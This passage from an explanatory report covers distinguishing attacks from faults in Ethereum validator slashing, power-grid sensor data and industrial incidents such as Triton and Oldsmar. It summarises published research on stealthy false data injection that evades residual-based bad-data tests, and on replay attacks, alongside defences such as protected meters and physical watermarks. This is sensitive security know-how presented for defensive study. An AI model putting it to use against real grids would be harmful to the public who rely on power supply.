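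Ethereum also takes an initial penalty at the moment of slashing, which used to be 1/32 of the validator's stake. The Pectra upgrade of 2025 changed both penalties. It also raised the maximum stake that earns rewards on a single validator from 32 to 2,048 ETH, so that large operators could merge their accounts. In *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251*, mike and barnabé (2023) pointed out that under the old rule, a validator with the new maximum stake would lose 64 ETH at once for a single mistake. They proposed a smaller initial penalty and a correlation penalty that rose with the square of the share of total stake slashed. Ethereum's *Electra* specification cut the initial penalty to 1/4,096 of the validator's stake but kept the correlation penalty proportional to the share slashed. It also stopped rounding the correlation penalty down to a whole number of ETH, which had made it zero for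 every small incident.

Suppose Ethereum slashes one 32-ETH validator and no others in the surrounding 36 days. The initial penalty is 32/4,096, or 0.0078 ETH. The correlation penalty is 32 × 3 × 32/43,800,000, or 0.00007 ETH. Ethereum also treats the validator as offline for 36 days, which costs about 0.05 ETH according to Figment's *Beyond the Basics*. The total is about 0.058 ETH, or 0.18% of the stake, most of it the ordinary penalty for missed votes.

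Suppose that validators holding a tenth of the stake, 4.38 million ETH, offend within the same period. If each has 32 ETH, there are nearly 137,000 of them. Each loses 32 × 3 × 0.1 = 9.6 ETH to the correlation penalty, and together they lose more than 1.3 million ETH. The table compares the old and new rules at the same total stake, leaving out any extra penalty for a halt in finality.

| Slashed within 36 days | Loss per 32-ETH validator before Pectra | Loss since Pectra |
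|---|---|---|
| One validator | about 1.05 ETH | about 0.058 ETH |
| 40 validators | about 1.05 ETH | about 0.061 ETH |
| One-tenth of all stake | about 10 ETH | about 9.65 ETH |
| One-third of all stake | 32 ETH | 32 ETH |

Pectra therefore cut the penalty for a lone offence by a factor of about 18 and left the penalty for a mass offence almost unchanged. An offender in the one-tenth case used to lose about ten times as much as a lone offender, and now loses more than 160 times as much. Kiln, a company that runs validators, describes the new model as more permissive towards operators' errors that do not threaten the network.

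### Who has been slashed

Rated's *Slashings* page counts 573 validators slashed between the network's launch in December 2020 and March 2026. The slashings fell on 151 different days, and the largest incident involved 77 validators. Slashing is rare for a network of this size. By February 2024, when the count was 414, owners had made deposits for about 1,174,000 validators, according to Consensys' *Understanding Slashing in Ethereum Staking*, so Ethereum had slashed roughly 1 in 2,800.

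Almost all the known causes are mistakes, most often an operator running the same key on two machines, perhaps so that one can take over if the other fails. While both machines have the same view of the chain, they sign identical votes and commit no offence. But if a block reaches one of them late, they may sign conflicting votes, which is an offence. Edgington wrote in *Part 2* of the Eth2 Book that, as far as anyone could determine, every slashing had come from duplicate keys. He later added one exception, a deliberate attack in 2023. Consensys overlooked that attack when it attributed all the cases known by February 2024 to operational error.

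One attack among 573 slashed validators would be a base rate of less than 0.2%. That figure is uncertain because Edgington gave a general judgement and did not count causes case by case. Rated attributes 227 of the 573 to people staking on their own, who have less reason to publish an investigation than a company with clients. Public records can also contain errors. *Don't Trust, Verify* examined data from Beaconcha.in, a popular website for looking up Ethereum activity, in which more than 75% of slashable offences seemed to have gone unpunished. All of these apparent cases were recording errors by the website.

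### Ankr's maintenance error

On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators that used SSV, a network that splits the running of each validator among several operators so that no single machine can bring it down. According to SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025), one validator was slashed at 11:51 UTC, and the other 39 in a wave that began at 13:17. By 13:25 SSV's engineers had established that all 39 belonged to one cluster, run by the same four operators. They contacted the owner, the staking company Ankr, at 13:38, and Ankr shut down the affected operators at 13:45. At 15:44 Ankr confirmed that it had started a second copy of the validators outside SSV during internal maintenance.

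Two waves of slashing on the same network within an hour and a half could have looked like an attack on SSV. The engineers found no sign in the operators' logs that SSV's machines had signed contradictory votes, so the conflicting signatures must have come from somewhere else. Logs from a company defending its own product would be weak evidence alone, but Ankr's admission supports them, because it went against Ankr's own interest. SSV Network had not settled the cause of the first slashing when it published. Unlock Blockchain attributes it to Allnodes, another staking company, which it says accidentally duplicated validators while moving them to a new set-up.

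Coincidences like this are less surprising than they seem. Slashings have happened on about one day in thirteen. If unrelated mistakes happened at random at that rate, two would fall on the same day about six times in five years, though rarely on the same staking network.

The incident also shows how small the penalties now are for a cluster of this size. CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing* reported a loss of 0.3 ETH for one validator and multiplied it by 40 to estimate the total. Under the Pectra rules, a 32-ETH validator would have paid an initial penalty of only 0.0078 ETH. Thirty-nine such penalties come to 0.305 ETH, so the reported 0.3 ETH was probably the whole cluster's initial loss. The formula added almost nothing for 39 validators offending together, because they held so little of the total stake.

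### A contradiction worth $20 million

The exception in Edgington's account came in April 2023. Validators often sell the space in their blocks to specialist builders, who assemble a block for the validator to propose. The sale goes through a *relay*, which is supposed to hide the block's contents until the validator can no longer profit from changing them. Flashbots' *Post mortem* describes how a malicious validator exploited a flaw in a relay's software to take about $20 million from "sandwich" bots, automated traders that place orders just before and after someone else's trade to profit from the price change. The validator saw the bots' orders and signed a second block that rearranged the trades in its own favour.

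Ethereum slashed the validator for signing two blocks, but the initial penalty was about 1 ETH, then worth less than $2,000. Michael Sproul, a developer of Ethereum software, wrote in *Unbundling attacks on MEV relays using RPC* that an attack like this is rational whenever the profit exceeds the penalty. The correlation penalty did not help, because the attacker needed only one validator. The Pectra upgrade has since lowered the penalty for such an offence, and the repaired relay software is now the main protection against a repeat.

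The two signatures did not show why the validator signed twice. By mid-May 2023 Ethereum had slashed 18 validators for signing two blocks, and only this case is known to have been deliberate. The better evidence of intent was that the signer made a fortune from the second block and, according to the auditing firm OtterSec, as reported by Unchained, had funded a wallet through a privacy service more than 18 days beforehand. An operator who leaves a backup machine running by mistake does neither. The definition of accountable safety uses "adversarial" for the violators it identifies, which includes Ankr's maintenance staff as well as this attacker.

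### Accidents that happen together

So far, the record goes against the designers' bet that many validators contradicting themselves at once is a sign of an attack. The one known attacker acted alone, and the large clusters with known causes were accidents. The reasoning behind the correlation penalty could still be right, because the penalty was designed to punish attempts to make two conflicting blocks final. Such an attempt would require contradictions on an enormous scale, and nobody is known to have tried one, so the reasoning hasn't been tested on that kind of attack.

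Accidents tend to hit many validators at once because one operator may use the same configuration for thousands of keys, and separate operators may use the same software, hardware or cloud provider. MigaLabs' *Obol* incident report records that in May 2023 two machines running the same keys caused 548 slashings on a test network in less than a day, nearly as many as the real network has had in its history. Shared equipment also causes validators to miss votes together. The staking company Solstice (2026) told the people whose funds it managed that a failed update in December 2025 had made between 100 and 500 validators miss votes for more than six hours, at an estimated cost of 1.08 ETH.

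A software bug could be much more expensive. If a program used by a tenth of the stake began to sign contradictory votes, each validator running it would lose 9.6 ETH, the same as if they had conspired. The formula has no term for who owns the validators, what software they run or whether anyone gained.

Buterin later treated correlation as a sign of shared control. In *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*, he argued that a large owner's mistakes, including accidental ones, tend to recur across all its accounts, even when those accounts are nominally separate. He and three co-authors proposed extending the principle to ordinary outages in *EIP-7716* (dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues, 2024), which would raise the penalty for missing a vote when unusually many other validators are offline. Correlation is better evidence of shared control than of intent,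 because it indicates a common cause whether or not anyone meant the failure to happen.

Investigators of a mass slashing would therefore have to look at how the contradictions fit together. An attacker trying to reverse final blocks needs votes for the same two rival chains, preferably from otherwise unrelated operators. Duplicate keys in one company's data centre are more likely to produce scattered disagreements about recent blocks. Even this pattern could mislead investigators, because an attacker can exploit other people's mistakes. In July 2019 a validator on Cosmos, another cryptocurrency network, signed two conflicting blocks because its main and backup machines were accidentally running at the same time. Buterin warned that if everyone kept such backups, an attacker could split the network so that the main machines saw one chain and the backups another. Without intending any harm,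 the owners would then sign the votes needed to make both chains final, and the proof would identify them instead of the attacker.

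## Faulty and falsified sensor readings in the power grid

PeerReview's witnesses cannot check what a machine observes in the outside world. Power companies have the same problem with their meters, since a properly signed message can still contain a false number. The meters all measure parts of the same electrical network, though, so the laws of physics limit which combinations of readings are possible. A broken meter usually produces an impossible combination, but an attacker who knows the network can choose false readings that are physically consistent with each other.

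### How a control centre finds a bad meter

A control centre needs to know how much power each line is carrying, so that it can decide which generators to run and whether the network would survive the loss of a line. Because meters are imperfect, it collects more readings than it strictly needs and calculates the condition of the network that fits them best. Engineers call this *state estimation*. In its simplest form, the readings follow the equation

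*z* = *Hx* + *e*

Here *z* is the list of readings, *x* is the list of unknown quantities (the *state*), and *e* is the list of measurement errors. *H* is a table of numbers, with a row for each reading and a column for each unknown, that converts any state into the readings that perfect meters would give. Its entries depend on which lines are connected and on their electrical properties. The unknowns are usually *voltage angles*, which describe how far the alternating voltage at each junction is ahead of or behind the voltage at a reference point. Engineers often use this linear approximation, although actual power flows are not quite linear.

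The software picks the state that makes the squared errors as small as possible, giving more weight to accurate meters:

*x̂* = (*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*Wz*

*W* holds the weights. The *residual* of each reading is the reading minus the value the estimate implies, so the list of residuals is *z* − *Hx̂*.

Suppose three equally accurate sensors measure the same quantity and read 100, 101 and 99. *H* is then a column of three ones, the estimate is the average, 100, and the residuals are 0, 1 and −1. If a fault adds 30 to the first reading, making it 130, the estimate rises to 110 and the residuals become 20, −9 and −11.

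Control centres commonly use two tests on the residuals. The *chi-square test* divides the square of each residual by the variance of that meter's normal error, then adds up the results. If only random errors are present, the total follows a chi-square distribution whose degrees of freedom are the number of readings minus the number of unknowns. With three sensors, one unknown and a normal error of about 1, the total should exceed 5.99 only 5% of the time. It was 2 before the fault and is 602 after it. The *largest normalised residual test* identifies the faulty sensor by dividing each residual by the spread expected for it, here about 0.82. The results are 24.5, −11.0 and −13.5, so the software discards the first sensor's reading and recalculates. The estimate returns to 100, the average of the other two readings.

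This works less well when several readings are wrong together. If the first two readings both rise by 30, the three readings are 130, 131 and 99, the estimate is 120, and the residuals are 10, 11 and −21. The chi-square test still raises an alarm, but the largest residual now belongs to the only accurate sensor. Once the software discards that sensor's reading, the other two agree at about 130. Two meters with the same wrong calibration could cause this by accident. *Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a survey of research on attacks against physical systems, describes a deliberate version called *data framing*, in which an attacker exploits the procedure for removing bad data.

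If all three readings rise by 30, they become 130, 131 and 129. The estimate becomes 130 and the residuals are still 0, 1 and −1, so neither test can detect the change.

### Errors that fit the physics

An attacker doesn't have to alter every meter, or alter each by the same amount. Suppose a substation receives 60 megawatts (MW) on one line and sends out 40 MW and 20 MW on two others, with a meter on each. To make the 40 MW flow look like 50, the attacker also has to raise the incoming reading from 60 to 70. The third meter can stay as it is, because 50 and 20 add up to 70.

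Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, gave the general rule. An attacker picks any error *c* to introduce into the estimated state and adds *Hc* to the readings. The proof, as set out in the longer version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), takes two lines:

(*H*ᵀ*WH*)⁻¹*H*ᵀ*W*(*z* + *Hc*) = *x̂* + *c*

(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

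The estimate moves by *c*, and the residuals do not change. If the original readings would have passed the test, the false ones pass too, however large *c* is. The same holds for any other test that uses only the residuals.

Every pattern of residuals is equally likely under this attack and under normal operation. A large residual is therefore better evidence of a broken meter or a clumsy attacker than of a skilled one. Ordinary faults seldom produce an error of the form *Hc* across several meters, because independent errors would have to fit that form by chance. The main exceptions are faults with a shared cause, such as a wrong setting copied to every meter that measures the same quantity.

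Liu and colleagues simulated the attack on five standard test networks with between 9 and 300 junctions. In every network, an attacker who didn't care which error resulted could introduce one by altering four meters. In the largest network, which has 1,122 readings, a computer found the four in about a tenth of a second. The number is so small because some junctions have only one line. Changing the voltage angle at such a junction affects only four readings: the flow at each end of the line and the power entering the network at each end.

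An attacker typically needed to control about 10 meters to change one chosen part of the state by a chosen amount, and between 55 and 140 to change ten parts in the largest network. When Liu and colleagues selected the meters at random instead of letting the attacker choose them, the attacker needed 30% to 70% of the network's meters for a reasonable chance of finding any false readings that would pass undetected.

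### What an attack would take

The attacker needs to know *H* and control the right meters or the channels that carry their readings. Both are difficult. *H* changes whenever a line fails or goes out of service for maintenance, and normally only the control centre has the current version. Many of the meters are inside guarded substations. Liu and colleagues wrote that such attacks faced strict real-world constraints and posed no immediate threat to power grids. They also noted that experienced operators might notice something odd even if the software did not.

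Their simulations used the linear approximation, which left open whether false readings would fool real software that uses the full nonlinear equations. Teixeira, Dán and colleagues (2010), in *A Cyber Security Study of a SCADA Energy Management System*, tested this on commercial control-centre software running a virtual network with 14 substations. They targeted the flow on one line between two substations. When they falsified only that reading, the software missed errors of up to 20 MW, but detected and removed the reading once the error exceeded 30 MW. They then changed seven readings at five substations together, calculating the changes from a simplified linear model that ignored the network's current operating condition.

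| Error added to the target reading (MW) | Resulting change in the software's estimate (MW) | Warnings about possible outages |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 2 |
| 50 | 51.0 | 2 |
| 100 | 101.5 | 10 |
| 150 | 152.3 | 27 |
| 200 | no estimate | – |

The coordinated attack introduced errors of up to 150 MW, on a line with a nominal flow of 260 MW, without triggering any bad-data alarms. At 200 MW the calculation did not reach an answer. But the software that checks how the network would cope with an outage issued 27 warnings instead of 2. An operator might respond by changing the network, which could be what the attacker wants. However, Teixeira and colleagues conceded that someone with this much knowledge and access could probably do more damage in other ways.

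Even an attacker who fools the estimate may find it hard to damage the grid. Suppose an attacker makes a heavily used line look less busy than it is, hoping that the control centre will send more power down it and overload it. Several earlier studies, using a simple model of the control centre's response, had found that this could work. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, repeated the attack on a synthetic model of the Texas grid with 2,000 junctions. They added *N−1 reliability*, a rule most large grids follow, which requires the network to stay within its limits after losing any one line or generator. In one example, the target line was carrying 77% of its capacity. The simple model predicted an overload, but the actual flow did not change, because other limits were already determining how much power each generator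 produced.

Chu and colleagues then assumed the attacker had complete knowledge of the control centre's software. They tested attacks on 25 lines that would come close to their limits after some other failure. The attacks overloaded eight of them, mostly by less than 10%, and only if a particular other line was also out of service. An attacker able to cut that line could cut several more and black out the area without falsifying any readings. In one example, the attacker had to control readings across more than 800 junctions.

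This result is for one artificial grid and covers only overloaded lines. False readings can also distort electricity prices, which a dishonest trader might exploit without damaging any equipment. Chu and colleagues also showed that an attack could make operators' screens show a network able to survive any single failure when the real network could not.

*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* says that most theoretical work has assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the network, although some of the methods it surveys learn what they need about the network's structure from the readings alone. Pan, Teixeira and colleagues (2017) argued in *Data Attacks on Power System State Estimation* that a realistic attacker has limited knowledge and resources. *Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) notes that ignoring limits on an attacker's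 access can exaggerate what an attack could achieve, because the false readings have to agree with the genuine ones that the attacker cannot change.

These demands suggest that such attacks cause very few wrong estimates. This would be hard to confirm from operating records, because a control centre that relied on residuals would not have noticed a successful attack.

### Protecting meters and changing the grid

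Better analysis of the residuals cannot reveal an error of the form *Hc*, so defenders have to change the system itself. One option is to make some meters impossible to falsify. If the protected readings alone are enough to determine the whole state, the attack cannot work, because *Hc* would have to be zero at every protected meter, which happens only when *c* is zero. This takes at least as many protected readings as there are unknowns, or about 300 of the 1,122 readings in the largest network that Liu and colleagues tested.

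In the three-sensor example, one protected sensor is enough. But if an attacker adds 30 to the other two, the ordinary test will discard the protected sensor's reading, as it did above, so the software has to be programmed to trust that sensor. Adding unprotected meters helps less. Teixeira and colleagues found that the extra meters raised the number of readings an attacker would have to alter, but did not make any vulnerable reading completely safe.

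Encryption protects a reading only after the sensor has taken it. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, point out that someone can falsify a temperature reading by heating the sensor. The encrypted message will then contain the wrong temperature.

Another defence is for the operator to change *H* secretly. For example, two identical lines between the same two substations might carry 50 MW each. An attacker who wants the total to look like 120 MW instead of 100 would add 10 to each reading. But if the operator has secretly adjusted one line so that it resists the flow twice as much, the lines now carry 67 and 33 MW. Adding 10 to each gives 77 and 43, whereas a real flow of 120 MW would split into 80 and 40, so the false readings no longer fit the physics and the residuals grow.

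The change has to affect the right part of the network. Teixeira and colleagues proved that, in the linear model, an attack remains undetectable if the change affects none of the power-flow readings that the attacker alters. The change also has to happen often, because an attacker who can see the readings may work out the new settings from them.

Weerakkody and colleagues therefore proposed adding a small extra system, with its own sensors, whose connection to the main one keeps changing according to a secret random sequence. They tested this in a simulation of four connected water tanks, where the attacker altered the pumps and tried to subtract the effect from every reading. An attacker who knew the secret sequence could change the water levels considerably without being detected, but one who knew only the range of settings it was drawn from was easy to detect.

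### Stuxnet and the secret test signal

An attacker who lacks a model of the system can use a *replay attack*, recording sensor readings while the plant is running normally, then sending them to the operators again while damaging the equipment. Sinopoli, in *TRUST Security Seminar*, compares this to burglars who play old security footage to the guards. Weerakkody and colleagues recount that Stuxnet, malware that attacked centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plants, hid its effects partly in this way.

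The recorded readings are consistent with one another because they were accurate when recorded. If the plant normally runs in a steady state, they also match what the operators expect, so the residuals look normal. A grid whose load rises and falls through the day would be harder to imitate, since a recording from noon might look strange at midnight.

In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed detecting recorded readings by adding a small random signal to the commands that control the plant. Genuine readings show the plant responding to the latest signal, while recorded readings show it responding to an old one. Engineers call the signal a *physical watermark*. It has the same purpose as the random number that a bank's computer might send to a customer's device. The device has to include that number in its reply, which shows that the reply is new.

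For example, suppose that every second a controller randomly sets a motor's speed to one revolution per minute above or below normal. The speed sensor has a typical error of 3 revolutions per minute, so no single reading shows the effect clearly. The controller records each change as +1 or −1, multiplies it by the next reading's difference from normal speed, and adds up the results. If the readings are genuine, the total after 100 seconds should be about 100, give or take 30. If they are a recording, they reflect old changes unrelated to the new ones, so the total should be about 0, give or take 32. A dividing line at 50 gives an error rate of about 5% in either direction. After 400 seconds, with the line at 200, both error rates fall below 0.1%.

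Real systems respond more slowly and in more complicated ways, but detectors can use the same principle. One design feeds the same secret signal to a simulated copy of the plant and checks whether the real readings rise and fall with the simulated ones. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) combines the signal with the usual residuals, keeps a running total of the evidence, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

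The signal makes the plant run slightly worse, because the controller keeps pushing the plant away from its best setting. A larger signal reveals a replay sooner but reduces performance more. In one simulation of the water tanks, Weerakkody and colleagues accepted a 30% increase in a combined measure of control error and effort. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, worked out when a replay attack is feasible and how to maximize detection for a given loss of performance.

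A failed test is fairly strong evidence of an attack if the readings otherwise look normal. A broken sensor would also fail to respond to the signal, but it would be more likely to freeze, drift or stop reporting than to produce realistic readings that contain an earlier signal. An operator who has kept the old signals can look for one that matches and find out when the recording was made. The most plausible innocent explanation would be a communications fault that resent stored data, which engineers could check for.

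The method depends on keeping the signal secret. Malware that has taken over the controller can read each command and imitate the response. The method also misses false data injection, in which the attacker adds an error to live readings. Those readings still contain the plant's response to the latest signal, so they pass the check. The secretly changing system described earlier was meant to detect such attacks.

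### Classifiers trained on faults and attacks

The defences described so far reveal false readings but mostly leave the operator to work out the cause. Some researchers have trained machine-learning programs to distinguish faults from attacks, using labelled examples of each. Abukhousa, Afroz and colleagues (2025), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd*, compared twelve such classifiers on a detailed simulation of a small grid with solar panels and a battery. The training data consisted of 22 seconds of voltages and currents, recorded 4,800 times a second. Besides normal operation, it contained eleven types of short circuit and six attacks, each lasting half a second. Four of the attacks changed the ratio that an instrument uses to scale its readings, and two interfered with the satellite signal that sets its clock.

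The best classifiers classified 99.88% of the test samples correctly. The test was very easy because each fault or attack occurred only once, so its training and test samples came from the same half second.

Abukhousa and colleagues then ran the classifiers on a new six-second stream with three faults and two attacks, all of types that had appeared in training. A classifier could leave a sample unclassified if its confidence was below 60%. The best neural network classified 98.8% of the stream and was right on 99.69% of the fault and attack samples it classified. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, had shared first place in the earlier test. On the new stream, it made no mistakes on the fault and attack samples it classified, but it classified only 48.7% of the stream. A related method classified 10.8%.

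The neural network took about 60 milliseconds on average to produce an answer, slightly longer than the 50 milliseconds that protective equipment allows. Classifiers like these usually need retraining when the grid's layout changes.

All the attacks were simulated, and the simulated attacker never adapted. An attacker who knew about the classifier could look for changes that resembled a short circuit. The labels are also doubtful evidence of intent. A technician who enters the wrong ratio during maintenance would produce the same readings as the "ratio attack", and a failing receiver could disturb a clock much as a false satellite signal does. The classifier identifies what happened to the instrument, but the waveforms may not contain enough information to show whether someone intended it.

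If attacks are rare, even a reliable classifier would mostly raise false alarms. Suppose 1 event in 1,000 is an attack and the classifier is right 99.7% of the time on both faults and attacks. An event it labels an attack then has only about a 25% chance of being one.

In *Differentiation Between Faults and Cyberattacks through Combined Analysis*, Ahsan, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a method for software that manages solar panels, batteries and other small power sources. The method uses more than electrical measurements. It compares three records of each reading: the value measured in the field, the value in the network message, and the value in the application's log. It also traces how the application used the reading, to see whether later calculations came out as expected.

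In one case, the field measurement, the network message and the application log all showed the same abnormal value, 1,972,302, and the program handled it correctly, which pointed to an equipment fault. In another, the field measurement was 1,156,740, but the message and the log both showed 1,430,308. The value had changed in transit, so the method classified the case as an attack that injected false data. When the three records agreed but a later calculation went wrong, it classified the case as an attack that corrupted the program's memory.

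This is better evidence than a waveform because it shows where the wrong value entered. Telling an attack from a fault still requires assumptions about who or what could have changed the value there. A faulty communication device might change a value in transit without any attacker, and an attacker who heated or rewired the sensor would leave three matching records, which the method would classify as a fault. The evaluation used five case studies with invented sequences of events, and an analyst chose which parts of the program to examine, so there is no accuracy figure.

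In the fifth case, Ahsan and colleagues did consider an attacker who tried to cause a misdiagnosis. The equipment had a real fault and reported 1,972,302, but the attacker changed the value in the network message to 1,896,739. The records no longer matched, so the method attributed the failure to false data injection. An operator who trusted that result would search the network and find the intruder, but would leave the faulty equipment in service.

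## Plant shutdowns and blackouts: deciding between attack and breakdown

Ahsan and colleagues knew the right answer to each of their case studies because the sequences of events were invented. Investigators of a real incident start from whatever the operators noticed, and they tend to look first for the kind of cause they deal with every day. When a safety controller at a Saudi petrochemical plant was hacked in 2017, engineers looked for a broken part. In 2011, an intelligence centre in Illinois reported that a foreign hacker was responsible for a water pump that had simply worn out.

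### Triton at Petro Rabigh

Petro Rabigh is a large refinery and chemical complex on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. It relied on Schneider Electric's Triconex safety controllers, which constantly check for dangerous conditions and shut equipment down automatically. In June 2017, one of them stopped part of the plant even though everything seemed to be working normally, according to the energy news outlet E&E News.

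The controller seemed the obvious cause. E&E News says that Schneider's specialists tested it at the plant and then took it to their laboratory. Schneider disputes this, saying in a statement quoted in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attack Was More Widespread Than Publicly Known* (2019) that it was not on site and that the customer removed the main processors and sent them to Schneider's laboratory in California. In both accounts, the laboratory found little wrong and the plant kept running.

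Disconnecting the controller from power had cleared its memory, along with any malicious program stored there, so the laboratory could test only whether the controller worked. A clean result was consistent with either an attack or an intermittent fault, like those that chip manufacturers often failed to reproduce for Google. Julian Gutmanis, a security specialist who helped investigate the later shutdown, said that Schneider had blamed the June incident on a mechanical failure, and that someone should have looked at what was happening in the rest of the plant. The attackers had two more months inside the network and ran their programs several times.

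On the evening of 4 August (Dark Reading gives the date as 7 August), the safety systems shut down part of the complex again. Engineers in the control room saw nothing unusual on their screens or on the plant floor. This time investigators searched the network as well as the controllers. They found regular signals passing between the office network and the engineering workstations, although the plant normally kept the two isolated. Someone had been operating those workstations remotely from the office network, and antivirus software had flagged a known hacking tool.

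At first, the investigators could not rule out a malicious employee. That theory became less likely when they learned that a badly configured firewall had given outsiders a way in. They also found the set of files later named Triton, which could read and rewrite the program inside a safety controller. The files were written for the exact model and software version that Petro Rabigh used. No malfunction produces a program like that, so finding it was far stronger evidence of an attack than an unexplained shutdown was.

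The intruders also reacted to the investigation. In mid-August they deleted Triton from the workstations. When the plant changed its passwords and began sending login codes by text message, they altered the phone numbers in its contact lists to receive the codes themselves. Because a fault does not respond to investigators, these reactions were the clearest sign that Petro Rabigh had an adversary in Wiener's sense.

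The attackers probably caused the shutdown by accident. E&E News's sources thought they wanted lasting access to the safety controllers so they could strike when they chose. According to *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022), the safety system stopped the process because a check on its code failed. A bug in the attackers' software exposed the attack, and a more careful programmer might have stayed hidden for longer.

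Motive was a poor guide to who the attackers were. In October 2018 the security company FireEye tied the intrusion, with "high confidence", to a state-owned research institute in Moscow, partly because someone using an internet address registered there had been reading reports about Triton. Yet Russia's relations with Saudi Arabia had been improving, and Iran was an obvious suspect. Suspected Iranian hackers had wiped tens of thousands of computers at Saudi Aramco in 2012, and a group linked to Iran had probed Petro Rabigh's networks.

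### A login from Russia

On 8 November 2011, an employee of the Curran-Gardner water district, near Springfield, Illinois, noticed problems with its control system. A computer repair company searched the logs and found a connection from a Russian internet address. Staff had also seen minor glitches over the previous two or three months, according to the state intelligence report quoted in Control Global's *Illinois Water Hack Causes Confusion* (2011). Two days after the discovery, the Illinois Statewide Terrorism and Intelligence Center reported a "cyber intrusion". It theorized that a hacker in Russia had made the control system switch on and off until a pump burned out.

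According to the *Illinois Water Pump Failure Report* (2011) by ICS-CERT, a federal team that responded to incidents in industrial control systems, the team learned of the claim on 16 November and found no support for it in the log file it received. In coordination with the FBI, it sent people to the site to interview staff, inspect the equipment and collect more records. On 23 November it announced that there was no evidence of an intrusion and that no malicious or unauthorised traffic had come from Russia.

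The login from Russia was real but authorised. Jim Mimlitz, whose company had set up the control system, was on holiday there in June when someone from the water district called and asked him to check some data. His username was in the log beside the Russian address, and he told the Associated Press (2011) that he could have cleared the matter up quickly if the investigators had phoned him. Chicagoist's *Illinois Water Facility Hacking Story Debunked* (2011), citing *Wired*, reported that the pump had reached the end of its life.

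The false diagnosis lasted 13 days from the intelligence centre's report. The error resembles picking out a crowded day and then asking how likely that day was. The login happened about five months before the pump failed, and anyone who searches five months of logs has a good chance of finding something odd. If a small utility has a 5% chance each month of an innocent but strange-looking login, it has about a 23% chance of at least one in five months. The investigators also had no evidence that whoever logged in had sent the pump any commands.

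### Oldsmar's extra zeros

At about 8 a.m. on 5 February 2021, an employee at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, reportedly saw someone connect to the control system remotely. Colleagues often did this, so the employee took no action. At about 1:30 p.m. the employee saw the setting for sodium hydroxide, which controls the water's acidity, rise from 100 parts per million to a dangerous 11,000, and changed it back. The following Monday the county sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, told reporters that the incident appeared to be the work of "a bad actor".

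Police said that computer logs supported this, but Snopes' *Was a Florida Water Treatment Plant Hacked?* noted at the time that no outside auditor had confirmed it. The plant had remote-access software and an operating system that Microsoft no longer supported, and leaked passwords, including some from Oldsmar, had appeared online a few days earlier. These facts show that an attack was possible, but they would have been equally true if an employee had made a mistake, so they do little to show that an attack took place.

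CyberScoop's *Did someone really hack into the Oldsmar, Florida, water treatment plant?* reports that an industry group, the Water Information Sharing and Analysis Center, suggested an innocent explanation early on. Someone allowed to change the setting might have meant to raise it from 100 to 110 or 111 and failed to delete the old zeros. Typing 110 in front of the last two zeros of 100 gives exactly 11,000. The match makes a slip somewhat more likely, although an attacker might also choose a round number.

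Two years later Al Braithwaite, Oldsmar's former city manager, called the incident a "non-event" that was over in two minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023). He said the FBI had found no evidence of outside access and had thought the employee praised for catching the change had probably made it. The FBI itself told CyberScoop only that it had not been able to confirm that a targeted intrusion had started the incident. The sheriff's office said its case was still open. By then officials had cited Oldsmar in Congress and when announcing new security rules for water companies.

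An honest mistake now seems more likely than an attack, but the public evidence does not settle the question. The FBI's failure to confirm an intrusion is evidence against one only to the extent that the plant's records would have shown it, and nobody has published those records. The employee's account is not enough on its own, because the employee, who would be the main witness to an attack, probably made the mistake if there was no attack.

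### How Spain looked for an attack on its grid

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. That afternoon, the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said his government was not ruling out any hypothesis, while the grid operator, Red Eléctrica, provisionally ruled out a cyberattack, according to Carbon Brief. *Spanish government rules out that a cyberattack caused nationwide blackout* (Spain in English, 2025) reports that in mid-May the government said nobody had attacked the grid operator. That statement did not cover the many companies that run power stations.

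Two days after the blackout, a government committee began work with two teams, one for digital systems and one for the electrical events. The Government of Spain's *Non-confidential version of the report of the committee for the analysis* (2025) describes how the digital team searched for an attack. It divided the industry into three levels: Red Eléctrica, the control centres that companies use to manage their power stations, and the power stations themselves. Investigators inspected systems on site at the first two levels, but for the power stations they relied on documents and on data requested through the control centres.

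The investigators gave the highest priority to the last 15 minutes before the collapse, up to 12:33, followed by the rest of that morning, then 27 April, then the remaining days of the preceding week. They looked for unauthorised logins, malicious programs, unexplained commands and unapproved changes to systems. They also looked for intruders moving between office networks and the networks that control machinery, which is how the attackers reached the safety controllers at Petro Rabigh. Other staff studied the methods used in earlier attacks on power grids, checked more than 1,000 internet addresses for known weaknesses, and watched online forums for anyone claiming responsibility or selling stolen data.

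More than 75 people in six teams worked on the investigation, according to a summary by the Government of Spain (2025), and collected about 133 gigabytes of data. They found no sign of an attack. They did find unpatched software, weak login procedures and control networks poorly separated from office networks, but nothing to suggest that anyone had exploited these weaknesses. The committee finished 49 days after the blackout.

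Its conclusion applies only to the organisations it examined. Companies supplied information voluntarily, some of it never arrived, and some companies did not collect their logs in one place. The search went back only seven days, whereas the group behind Triton had been in its victim's network since 2014, according to Rob Lee of the security company Dragos. If an attacker had broken into a Spanish company in March, the evidence of entry would have fallen outside those seven days. But the attacker would also have had to act on the day of the blackout to cause it, and that should have left traces in the minutes the investigators searched most carefully.

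### Reconstructing the blackout

Investigators used the electrical evidence to answer a different question, whether known grid conditions were enough to explain the collapse. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts led by specialists from Austria and Hungary, whose networks were not affected. The panel's final report came out on 20 March 2026, almost eleven months after the blackout.

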